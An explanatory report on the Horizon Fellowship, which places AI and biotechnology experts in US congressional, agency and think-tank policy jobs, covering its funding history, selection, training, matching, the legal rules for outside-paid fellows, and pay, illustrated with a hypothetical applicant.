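# The Horizon Fellowship: selection, training, placements and pay

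## What the fellowship is for, where it came from and which subjects it covers

The Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in full-time policy jobs in Washington, DC, for up to two years. Fellows work in federal agencies, congressional offices and committees, or think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ("Horizon"), a nonprofit founded in 2022, selects the fellows, trains them and pays their salaries, while the host office or think tank directs their work. In a job advert from early 2026, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected to place another 35 that year, which would be its largest group so far.

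Horizon intends the fellowship as a way into government for people who have not worked there. According to its announcement for the 2027 cohort, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon asks applicants for knowledge of a technology but not for policy experience.

### The shortage of technical staff

Congress writes laws about these technologies with far fewer professional staff than it had a generation ago. Much of its subject-matter expertise is in its committees, the groups of members that draft bills and run investigations. House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023, according to Congressional Research Service figures charted in Lenhart (2026), *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*. Most of the fall came between 1994 and 1995, from 1,947 to 1,258, when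 a new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich kept a campaign promise to cut committee staff by a third. The total has hardly passed 1,500 since.

Noveck (2025) gave a similar estimate in written testimony to the House in December 2025, putting committee staff roughly 40 percent below the 1980 level. By Noveck's figures, the three agencies that supply Congress with research, audits and budget estimates have lost 45 percent of their expertise since the mid-1970s. Meanwhile, Congress's work has grown. A 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, reduced the deference that courts give to agencies' readings of the law, and Noveck argues that this moved responsibility for complex regulation from agency specialists to congressional offices.

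These figures cover staff of every kind, so they don't measure how many people in Congress understand machine learning or virology. The evidence on AI is more anecdotal but points the same way. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, reported in October that no member of the House appeared to employ a personal aide who worked on AI alone. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Aides in other offices cover AI along with other topics and usually get their technical knowledge from committee staff briefings, so the cuts to committees matter here. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that aides come to him for help knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

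Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose in 1972. Over 23 years the office wrote some 750 reports at the request of committee heads, until Gingrich's push for smaller government ended it. The nearest replacement is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Transformer says the team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019, and quotes Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who calls it "better than nothing" but no full substitute. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that members of both parties introduced another bill in November 2026 to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment.

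The gap is harder to measure in federal agencies. Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) recommends that Congress fund the rebuilding of technical recruitment and require each agency to list the AI skills and positions it will need to fill over the next two years. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an endorsement of Horizon for donors that appears to date from before 2025, reports that fewer than 1 percent of people who earn a PhD in AI go into government, though this is a cruder indicator. Founders Pledge attributes the low share to slow, confusing hiring and pay well below what companies offer.

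AI companies supply some of the missing knowledge through briefings, according to Transformer, and they have an obvious stake in what lawmakers conclude from them. An office with no expert of its own has trouble telling which parts of a company's advice to distrust. The case for something like the Horizon Fellowship rests on this problem as much as on the headcounts.

### Founding and funding

The idea for the fellowship grew out of a hiring problem. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, trained as a political scientist, spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then joined the team that launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that when he was hiring for CSET in 2019, many candidates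 knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky hires. He often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical candidates somewhere to learn about policy, but found very few programs that would teach them.

Zwetsloot took the idea to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that already provided most of CSET's money. Its main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Zwetsloot had no legal entity and had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project for a trial cycle. In Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said that Horizon's founders began "as consultants to Open Phil" and that even then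 the grantmaker took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

Politico itself wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Open Philanthropy paid for the first cohort and, on its page introducing the 15 fellows of 2022, called the program "our Technology Policy Fellowship". Levine and Zwetsloot both say that Open Philanthropy did not steer the choice of fellows.

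The seed money came to about $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A much larger gift followed, $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings, puts all recorded grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024 at $30.1 million. Five donors account for nearly all of it:

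| Donor | Amount | Year in the filings | Kind of donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $11.8 million | 2023 | Foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 2024 | Donor-advised fund |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 2022 | Donor-advised fund |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | 2024 | Donor-advised fund |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | $0.3 million | 2024 | Donor-advised fund |

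Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reproduces Horizon's own tax returns, lists contributions of $11,937,990 for 2022. That is exactly the Good Ventures gift plus a $100,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. So Horizon almost certainly recorded the "2023" gift in 2022, and it started as an independent organization with virtually all its money from one couple's philanthropy. The 2022 total appears to include neither the original $2.9 million nor the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy presumably spent the $2.9 million on the first fellows before Horizon could pay them itself. The $6.5 million is more than the $4.4 million Horizon took in during all of 2023, so the foundation may have paid it in parts.

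Later money came through other channels. Nearly three fifths of the $30.1 million came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor puts money in and recommends where it should go, but the sponsor's name appears on the grant, so it is unclear whether these donors were new supporters or old ones. Among donors who gave under their own names, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation contributed $75,000 and the Maurice Amado Foundation $25,000. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also lists the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

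According to Siviq, Horizon took in $13.1 million and spent $5.2 million in 2024, and ended the year with net assets of $19.9 million. That would cover nearly four years of spending at the 2024 rate, but less time with cohorts as large as 2026's.

### The focus areas

Horizon describes its field as "emerging technology", a loosely defined term. In practice, AI and biosecurity have dominated from the start, and both are also priorities for Open Philanthropy. Politico reported that in spring 2023 Open Philanthropy granted the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Many of the movement's members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI and pandemics. Critics of the fellowship object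 to Open Philanthropy's ties to the movement.

**AI.** AI policy covers both the most advanced models and ordinary software. Its questions include whether developers should need a license or have to report dangerous incidents, which chips American firms may sell to China, and how the government should fund AI research, defend its networks, or check automated decisions for bias. Fellows have worked on several of these. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to the Washington Examiner. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on policy under the CHIPS and Science Act, which has several provisions on AI research. Another early fellow studied how to audit AI tools for equity.

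The qualifying expertise is just as mixed. Open Philanthropy listed ten AI fellows in 2022. A computational astrophysicist who had helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers for research while working at the chipmaker Nvidia went to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. A Stanford student in master's programs in computer science and international policy went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A researcher on algorithmic fairness joined a project on equity in government technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Fellows clearly did not have to write code, since the ten also included a doctoral student in war studies and someone who had guided start-ups through federal procurement.

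**Biotechnology and biosecurity.** Biotechnology is the use of living systems to make things, and its policy questions include research funding, competition with other countries and laboratory safety. Biosecurity is the narrower work of preventing and preparing for outbreaks of disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. All five fellows outside AI in the first cohort were labeled "biosecurity", while Horizon's recent announcements use the term "biotechnology". Fellows have worked on both. One early fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' program of free COVID tests and masks, as Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and another studied biotech research in Russia. A biosecurity fellow in Senator Todd Young's office concentrated on the senator's role as a commissioner on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

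Medicine and public health are the natural backgrounds for fellows, but experience in arms control has also qualified. The first five fellows included a physician, a specialist in infectious disease control, and a lawyer who worked on nonproliferation treaties and went to the Pentagon's policy office. Brian O'Neil, a later fellow, finished a master's degree in biohazardous agents and emerging infections in 2025. He went first to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then to a post in the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*.

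The two areas overlap, and the clearest case is a data scientist who was a fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology. According to a profile quoted by the Washington Examiner, the fellow researched export controls and "their ability to mitigate converged AI and bio risks". The worry is that an AI system trained on good biological data might help someone design a dangerous biological agent. To prevent this, a government can restrict the chips that train the system and the machines that produce the data.

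The Commerce Department did the second of these in January 2025, when it placed new controls on high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many properties of single cells, and certain mass spectrometers, which identify the molecules in a sample. Drug companies use both instruments, and both produce the high-quality data that biological design models need, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies explained (FDD, 2025). No published source links the fellow to this rule, but it does show why the job required someone who knew both fields. A biologist could say what the instruments measure, but the case for controlling them depends on what a model can learn from the results.

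Jassi Pannu, the physician in the first cohort, now works on the same subject. In testimony to Congress in December 2025, Pannu (2025) proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI models, be given authority to define which few biological models pose risks to society. Pannu also asked for a framework of controls on biological data.

**Other emerging technologies.** This area is small. In late 2023, The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that one of Horizon's fellows worked on space and most of the others had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. A member of the first cohort whose research was partly in quantum information joined as an AI fellow. A few projects have been broader, such as one on technology infrastructure in Africa. The 2027 announcement mentions "other emerging technologies" without naming any, so applicants largely have to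 argue for themselves which questions and qualifications belong here.

Horizon defines expertise broadly in all the subject areas. Applicants can show it through coursework, a job, research, policy writing or serious private study, according to the announcement that Binghamton University reposted, and past fellows include historians and lawyers as well as engineers and doctors.

The first cohort had ten AI fellows and five in biosecurity, but later sources are not detailed enough to show whether that balance has shifted. In the early 2026 advert, the Horizon Institute for Public Service described its 80-odd fellows as "primarily in AI and biotech policy" and gave no split. Horizon's other programs have leaned toward AI. In 2023 it ran a weekend workshop on biosecurity careers with Brown University, but its three separate programs in 2026 all focus on AI. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship quickly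 places experienced professionals in executive branch offices. The Career Accelerator in AI policy is mostly virtual and, as La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) explains, is for people who are not mainly seeking a full-time placement of one or two years. Harvard's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026) advertises the third, a three-day workshop on AI policy careers.

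## From application to job offer: selection, training and matching

Horizon selects one cohort a year, and nearly a year can pass between an application and the first day of work. These are the dates for the 2027 cohort, the latest, from the announcement that Binghamton University reposted:

| Stage | Dates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Due August 30, 2026 | Applicants answer written questions |
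| Selection | Most offers by the end of November 2026 | Interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test |
| Training | January to March 2027 | Part-time remote course, ending with a weekend in Washington |
| Matching | April to May 2027 | Fellows apply to host organizations and choose among offers |
| Placement | Usually from summer 2027 | Full-time work at the host |

Katrin, a hypothetical applicant, is a software engineer in Pittsburgh who has spent five years testing machine-learning tools for a company that supplies hospitals. She has a bachelor's degree and is a permanent resident but not a citizen. She has never worked in policy, though she has written a few articles on how hospitals should check diagnostic software before buying it.

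### Levels and eligibility

Horizon appoints fellows at three levels, mainly according to experience. The level also affects pay and, for junior fellows, the choice of track.

| Level | Typical experience | Tracks open |
|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Less than 3 years of full-time work and no PhD | Think tank only |
| Fellow | 3 or more years of relevant full-time work, or a PhD | Executive branch, Congress or think tank |
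| Senior fellow | 12 or more years of full-time work, with extensive leadership experience | Executive branch, Congress or think tank |

Horizon describes these thresholds as typical, so they are somewhat flexible. A PhD counts in place of work experience. Someone who finishes a doctorate in spring 2027 without ever having held a full-time job can enter as a fellow and go to a federal agency. A programmer with two years in industry would normally be a junior fellow and could only go to a think tank. Katrin's five years put her at the middle level.

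The senior level is new in this cycle. Horizon expects senior fellows to lead areas of work and advise senior decision-makers. The 2026 cohort had no separate senior level, and its junior level was a branch of the think tank track, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website. A year earlier, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a call for applicants on the forum LessWrong, advertised "entry-level and mid-career roles".

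Every fellow needs the right to work in the US and has to live in or near Washington during the placement, according to Horizon's posting on a Rutgers job board. Students can apply if they graduate by summer 2027, and everyone must be able to start full-time work by August.

The rules for non-citizens are clearest in material from earlier cohorts. The 2025 cohort was open to citizens, green card holders and students on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets international students work in their field after graduating, normally for a year. For the 2024 cohort, Horizon accepted students on OPT only in the think tank track and only during their first year of OPT. It did not accept the longer extension available to science and engineering graduates, and it did not sponsor work visas. A student on OPT who began a 12-month placement would have little or no time left for a second term.

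Green card holders have more choice, but many executive branch jobs require a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. In its call for the first cohort, Open Philanthropy said that this requirement is most common at national security agencies, and that green card holders can work in most congressional offices and think tanks.

The program's organizers were more discouraging in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2021. They wrote that non-citizens have difficulty getting a clearance and that executive branch offices are "generally hesitant" to take them. Congressional offices may legally take permanent residents, but some prefer citizens. The organizers expected non-citizens to match most easily with think tanks.

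Katrin would have liked to test AI systems for the Department of War. Because she holds a green card, she has little chance of getting the security clearance she would probably need, so she applies for the Congress track and accepts that a few offices may turn her down for the same reason. She has to choose early because Horizon now asks applicants to pick a single track. Open Philanthropy let its applicants name several tracks and narrow them to one in the final stages.

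### The application and what Horizon looks for

Katrin first fills in a short form, most of which consists of administrative questions and answers of no more than 100 words each, according to Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)*. The form does not save unfinished answers, so she would do well to draft them elsewhere. Interviews, reference checks and a paid work test follow. Horizon's announcement does not describe the test, but a work test is usually a small piece of the job itself, which here might mean explaining a technical issue to an official in one page.

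The initial application used to require much more writing. For the first cohort, Open Philanthropy asked for a CV, a personal statement of up to 700 words, an essay of up to 500 and a statement of motivation of up to 200. It also asked early-career applicants for a transcript and think tank applicants for a writing sample. According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the second cohort's application replaced the personal statement and statement of motivation with a series of short answers but kept the 500-word essay.

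A few 100-word answers give Horizon less evidence of how someone reasons, so the later steps presumably matter more than before. The reference checks may also be new, since PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a posting for the previous cohort, mentions written questions, interviews and paid work tests but no references.

Horizon writes that it values "attitude, abilities, and knowledge more than formal credentials". Applicants can be self-taught and don't need a PhD or policy experience. Katrin's years of testing software and her articles both count.

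Applicants must also be able to explain what they know to people outside their field. Open Philanthropy wanted think tank applicants to be interested in presenting complex ideas to "non-technical policy audiences", and applicants in the other two tracks to have strong writing and speaking skills. It wanted congressional fellows to enjoy working on several issues at once in a fast, politically complicated setting. Executive branch fellows needed deeper expertise and some patience with bureaucracy.

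Degrees mattered more in the early program. Open Philanthropy strongly preferred executive branch fellows to have a graduate degree and think tank fellows to have a PhD or another terminal degree. Junior fellows needed a bachelor's or master's degree, mainly because host organizations "tend to value traditional credentials", according to *AMA*. The organizers offered to ask hosts about promising applicants who had not finished college. Horizon has since relaxed its own requirements, but the hosts still decide whom to take. An applicant with an unusual background whom Horizon accepts in November may still face a host's preference for degrees in April.

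Motivation is harder to judge. Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that Horizon has to select people who are willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run, because it wants them to stay in public service after the fellowship. He also said Horizon looks for humility and a variety of perspectives. In 2021, when Open Philanthropy still ran the program, the organizers wrote that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of AI and biosecurity.

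Horizon encourages people who doubt their qualifications to apply anyway, saying that good candidates often rule themselves out too quickly. In its calls for the 2025 and 2026 cohorts, but not the 2027 cohort, it added that this was especially true of people from underrepresented groups.

Horizon does not appear to publish the number of applicants, so it is unclear how hard the fellowship is to get. Cohorts grew from 15 fellows in 2022 to 20 in 2023 and, according to Longterm Wiki, 27 in 2025. Horizon planned for 35 in 2026.

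A rough comparison is the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, for which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security chose 25 people from more than 270 applicants, or about 9 percent (*Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity*, 2025). That fellowship is part-time, and its members can keep their jobs. Horizon pays a full salary and takes people at almost any career stage, which should attract more applicants, though the move to Washington will put some off.

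In MisuJob's *Senior Program Associate*, the staff advert from early 2026, Horizon called staff capacity the "biggest bottleneck" to expansion. In 2021, the organizers were already more worried about finding people to run the program than about finding good applicants. If they were right, Horizon probably turns away some people it would accept with more staff.

### Training

Katrin gets her offer in late November and starts training in January. The training is remote and part-time, lasts about ten weeks and ends with one weekend in Washington. She keeps her job in Pittsburgh throughout because Horizon doesn't pay fellows a salary until their placements begin.

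Horizon's 2027 announcement gives no weekly hours for the training. Open Philanthropy told its second cohort to expect 7 to 10 hours a week of readings, online talks and interactive sessions, plus a remote weekend near the start. Over ten weeks, that comes to 70 to 100 hours, not counting weekend sessions. The first cohort's course was shorter, at about 7 hours a week for eight weeks.

The curriculum covers how the federal government works and practical policy skills such as writing memos and analyzing policy options. Experienced policy professionals also give advice as guest speakers. Katrin already knows how diagnostic software fails, but she may not know which agency approves it, which congressional committees oversee that agency, or why a bill that authorizes a program doesn't by itself fund it.

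She will also have to change how she writes. An engineer's test report often begins with the method and works toward the findings, while a policy memo usually opens with the recommendation because the official may read only the first paragraph.

Seventy to 100 hours of training is about two weeks of full-time work. That is enough to learn the vocabulary and write a decent memo, but fellows must learn most of what they need to know about policy on the job. The training's more immediate use is to prepare them for matching. One of its three stated aims under Open Philanthropy was to help participants find promising hosts, and Horizon says the course and the networking prepare fellows "to secure strong placement offers". At the closing weekend, Katrin meets dozens of people who work on technology policy, just before she must start asking for interviews.

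In the first two cohorts, members of the Congress track spent three weeks in full-time training in Washington with a partner organization, in either January or June, and then three weeks looking for an office in person. Open Philanthropy paid them from the first day of training because they had to move and be available full-time. Horizon now puts all tracks through the same process. Under the old system, Katrin would have had to leave her job before any office had offered her a place, although she would have had an income while she looked. The current process is safer for her, but she gets much less time in Washington before her interviews.

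### Matching

In April, Katrin starts looking for a host office. Fellows choose which hosts to pursue rather than being assigned to one. Horizon introduces them to hosts, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews.

Open Philanthropy described this help in more detail for the early cohorts. Staff first discussed with each person which hosts might suit them, then put them in touch with current and former employees for informal conversations. They also gave feedback on writing samples and coached people for interviews. Once someone had a shortlist, staff introduced them to the hiring managers, and later helped with the host's paperwork. The introductions may be the most valuable part for a newcomer. Katrin could find the name of a committee's staff director herself, but she would have trouble getting a reply.

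Suppose she approaches six offices, interviews with four and receives two offers, one from a House member's personal office and one from a Senate committee that handles health. She then decides which to accept. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two sides talk about their needs and interests to see whether there is a mutual fit, and that someone had recently compared Horizon's work to a dating app.

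Horizon says most fellows receive more than one placement offer. Hosts want fellows partly because Horizon pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy expected strong demand from the start, based on conversations with possible hosts and the record of two older programs. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, received seven placement offers for each of its fellows in 2020. In 2019, 100 offices were interested in 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Both figures are for congressional placements, so they are weaker evidence of demand at agencies and think tanks.

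A fellow can still end up without an offer. In the first two cohorts, people in the executive branch and think tank tracks had two months after training to find a host, and anyone who didn't find one had to leave the program. Open Philanthropy called them "finalists" during this period and "fellows" only once a host had accepted them. Horizon now calls participants "fellows" from the start of training, but they still have to match with a host before it pays them a salary. Its 2027 announcement mentions no fallback for someone who has no host by the end of May.

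It seems rare for a fellow to go without a placement. Horizon puts its matching rate at "nearly 100%". Its staff advert from early 2026 claimed a 100% placement rate, so at least one fellow may have gone without a placement since then. If Katrin were not matched, she would have lost some evenings and a weekend or two but would still have her job in Pittsburgh.

Instead, she accepts the Senate committee's offer in May. She and the committee agree on a July start date, and she gives notice at work and looks for somewhere to live in Washington.

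## Placements: the three kinds of host, how long they last and what they pay

When Katrin starts at the Senate committee in July 2027, Horizon will pay her, but the committee's staff will assign and supervise her work. This arrangement is the same at every host.

The rules that let a private nonprofit pay fellows' salaries differ by host. For federal agencies, the text of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law on temporary staff assignments, supports the arrangement. For Congress, the permission seems to come from the House's and Senate's own rules, though Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* and the Washington Examiner both reported that the IPA allows it in Congress as well as in agencies.

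| Host | Basis for outside pay | Time limit | Public record of the fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| House office or committee | Ethics exception for fellows | "Temporary", with no fixed maximum | No required filing |
| Senate office or committee | Senate Rule 41, which requires reports | No fixed maximum | Quarterly reports |
| Federal agency | IPA | Two years, plus up to two more | Agency keeps a written agreement |
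| Think tank | No special permission needed | Up to Horizon and the host | No required filing |

### Congress

A fellow in a member's personal office works on that member's interests, which can cover many subjects. A committee fellow works on bills and hearings in the committee's area. Open Philanthropy's description of the job, which Politico quoted in 2023, included "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues".

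Politico asked several offices what their fellows did. The House Science Committee said policy staff directed its AI fellow's work on the committee's priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. The Senate Commerce Committee had since hired its CHIPS Act fellow full-time. Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich's office said senior aides and legislative staff always supervised its AI fellow.

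These offices were answering a reporter's questions about outside influence, so they had a reason to stress supervision and play down the fellows' role. But photographs show at least two fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Senator Mike Rounds, at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, where senators met the heads of technology companies.

By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. That split is fairly even for a program whose critics associate it with one political network, but it covers only 15 of the about 80 fellows placed by then, and it is unclear whether committee staff are included. There seems to be no public list of placements for the 35 fellows planned for 2026.

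The House generally forbids its offices to accept donated goods or services for official work, including the work of a free employee, but its ethics committee makes an exception for fellows. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023), last updated in June 2026, describes a fellow as someone who serves temporarily through an established mid-career education program while still receiving "the usual compensation" from a sponsoring employer.

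That description fits an engineer on loan from a company better than it fits a Horizon fellow, who has usually left another job and starts getting paid by Horizon when the placement begins. House offices have taken Horizon fellows since at least 2023, so they seem to read the exception broadly.

The House Ethics Committee adds that the organization running a fellowship should have no affiliation with a congressional office and should be willing to confirm in writing that it sponsors the fellow. Members and their staff may not raise money for a program that places fellows in their own offices.

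A House committee can take on a fellow to add a specialist without giving up a staff position or paying a salary. The Speaker caps the number of employees each committee can have, and fellows don't count toward the cap. Fellows get no House benefits, and the committee may not use its funds to reimburse their travel, though Horizon could.

The handbook sets no maximum length for a fellow's service, but it limits "detailees", who are employees on loan from another body, to 12 months or the end of the two-year Congress, whichever comes first. Committees can borrow detailees only from government departments and agencies, so Horizon can't use that arrangement to place its own staff.

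**Senate rules.** The Senate relies more on disclosure. Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report to the Senate's ethics committee on anyone who works for a Senate office for more than four weeks with pay from outside the federal government. Under guidance from the Senate Ethics Committee (2021), offices should file the report when the person starts, every quarter after that, and on departure. For any fellow who will work full-time for more than 90 days, offices must also file an agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

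Katrin's supervisor will therefore file reports on her throughout the year, and she will sign the agreement. She may also have to disclose her finances if her pay reaches a threshold, which was $132,552 in 2021 and rises with federal pay. Her $130,000 salary is probably below it, but a senior fellow's would be above it.

If Katrin had taken the House member's offer, the public might have had no official record of her fellowship. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) complained about this to a House committee during the pandemic. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton testified that the House kept no records of its fellows. The Senate's forms were public but could be read only at the Senate records office. Of 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14 percent did not name the source of the fellow's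 pay.

House committees still have to disclose less than Senate offices. The 2026 handbook requires them to list detailees in public monthly reports but has no such requirement for fellows.

**The IPA probably doesn't apply to congressional offices and committees.** It lets certain outside bodies assign staff to a "Federal agency". The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines that term to cover executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The list omits Members' offices and congressional committees. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but its current regulation repeats the list without adding any.

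Horizon could probably use the IPA to send an economist to the Congressional Budget Office, but Senate rules apply to Katrin's committee.

### Executive agencies

Agency fellows usually work on a narrower subject than congressional fellows. For example, one data scientist studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Washington Examiner reports that this fellow later received an offer to continue working in government.

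Horizon names the Departments of Commerce and State among its past hosts, along with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Politico also found fellows at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and Horizon lists the White House in its 2026 staff advert.

Federal law generally forbids government employees to take a private salary for their official work. The IPA provides a way around this, and an assignment from a nonprofit involves several steps:

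1. The agency certifies that the nonprofit is eligible. One of its main functions must be to provide services such as research, advice or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Horizon could point to its training of policy staff.
2. The agency, the nonprofit and the fellow sign a written agreement. It covers the fellow's duties, supervision and pay, and which conflict-of-interest laws apply.
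3. The fellow joins the agency, either on a temporary federal appointment or "on detail", which means remaining the nonprofit's employee. A detail suits Horizon's model because the nonprofit keeps paying the salary.

The agency can reimburse all, some or none of the cost. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guidance page for agencies, suggests that whichever side benefits more should usually pay more. But if an agency puts a fellow in a job with a set federal pay grade and Horizon's salary is below the minimum for that grade, the agency must make up the difference.

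Under the U.S. Code, an assignment can last up to two years, and the head of the agency can extend it by up to two more, so Horizon's two-year limit is stricter than the law's. The law also lets either side end an assignment early.

A fellow on assignment at a federal agency may lead a project, hand out tasks and set deadlines, but may not rate federal employees' performance or discipline them. This matters most for Horizon's new senior fellows, because Horizon expects them to lead areas of work.

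Two of the IPA rules fit the fellowship badly. The first, in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), requires at least 90 days in a "career position" with the outside organization before the assignment. Horizon starts paying fellows only when their placements begin, so a new fellow would not have been employed there for 90 days before starting at an agency.

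Horizon may put its agency fellows on the payroll earlier than its announcement suggests, or it may use a different legal route for some of them. For instance, the ban on private salaries doesn't cover people who serve the government without federal pay. The 2027 announcement mentions neither the IPA nor any alternative.

OPM also tells agencies that the IPA program is "not to be used as a mechanism to facilitate career changes" and that they should not offer permanent appointments to people on assignment. This is awkward for Horizon, which advertises the fellowship as a way to launch a career in public service. OPM's regulation contains no such prohibition, so this looks more like advice than a legal bar, and a former fellow could presumably compete for an advertised job like anyone else. Still, if the fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security arrived under the IPA, a job offer from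 the same agency would go against OPM's guidance.

### Think tanks

Think tanks are private organizations, so Horizon needs no special legal permission to pay someone who works at one. Horizon and the think tank can agree on the terms themselves.

Fellows at think tanks mostly do research, write for publication and brief officials, under the direction of the think tank's staff. The fairness researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology is an example from the first cohort. These fellows have less direct influence than those in government, since officials can ignore a paper. But they can usually publish under their own names, while much of what Katrin writes will be internal memos or text issued in the committee's name.

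The hosts cover a wide political range. They include the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fellows have also gone to the RAND Corporation and to CSET, Zwetsloot's former employer.

### How long placements last

Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, and their placements last six months. Fellows and senior fellows have 12-month placements, which a second term can extend to two years in total. Horizon's wording leaves it unclear whether junior fellows can also renew, although a listing on a Rutgers job board describes the fellowship in general as "1-2 years of funding".

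In 2023, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Politico that the program's cost would depend on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend for another year, so a second term requires both the fellow and the host to agree.

Six months is enough for a junior fellow to finish a research paper or two, but it leaves little time to build a reputation. Twelve months is also short for work in Congress, where bills that don't pass expire at the end of each two-year Congress. If Katrin works from July 2027 to July 2028, she will arrive six months into one Congress and leave six months before it ends. She could help draft a bill on diagnostic software and leave before the final vote. With a second fellowship term, she would see the end of that Congress and the start of the next, possibly under a new committee chair.

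### Pay

Pay depends on the fellow's level, and Horizon advertises the same terms for every kind of host. These are the terms for the 2027 cohort, from the announcement that Binghamton University reposted:

| | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |
| Stipend in place of benefits | $17,000 | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Professional development | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
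| Relocation to Washington, if needed | Up to $3,000 | Up to $3,000 | Up to $3,000 |

Katrin's first-year package is therefore worth at most $153,000. If she stayed a second year on the same terms, she would get $150,000, since she would not need to move again. The $17,000 stipend is especially useful because House fellows get no House benefits and people on detail to an agency can't join the federal health insurance program.

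Fellows in the 2026 cohort received $113,000 a year plus $15,000 for health care, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). Grantable lists the same $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for relocation. The maximum is therefore $134,000, up $19,000, or about 17 percent, in one year. Junior fellows' base pay rose by only 4 percent, from $75,000.

The $78,000 junior figure is almost certainly an annual rate, so a junior fellow earns about $39,000 in salary over six months. Horizon's terms for 2026 described the $75,000 as a "year equivalent". The 2027 announcement omits those words, but if Horizon paid $78,000 in salary for six months, junior fellows would earn the equivalent of $156,000 a year, well above the $130,000 for fellows with more experience.

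It is less clear whether Horizon also halves the stipends. A junior fellow who moves to Washington would get up to $52,000 in all if Horizon halves the stipends for benefits and professional development, and up to $62,000 if it pays them in full.

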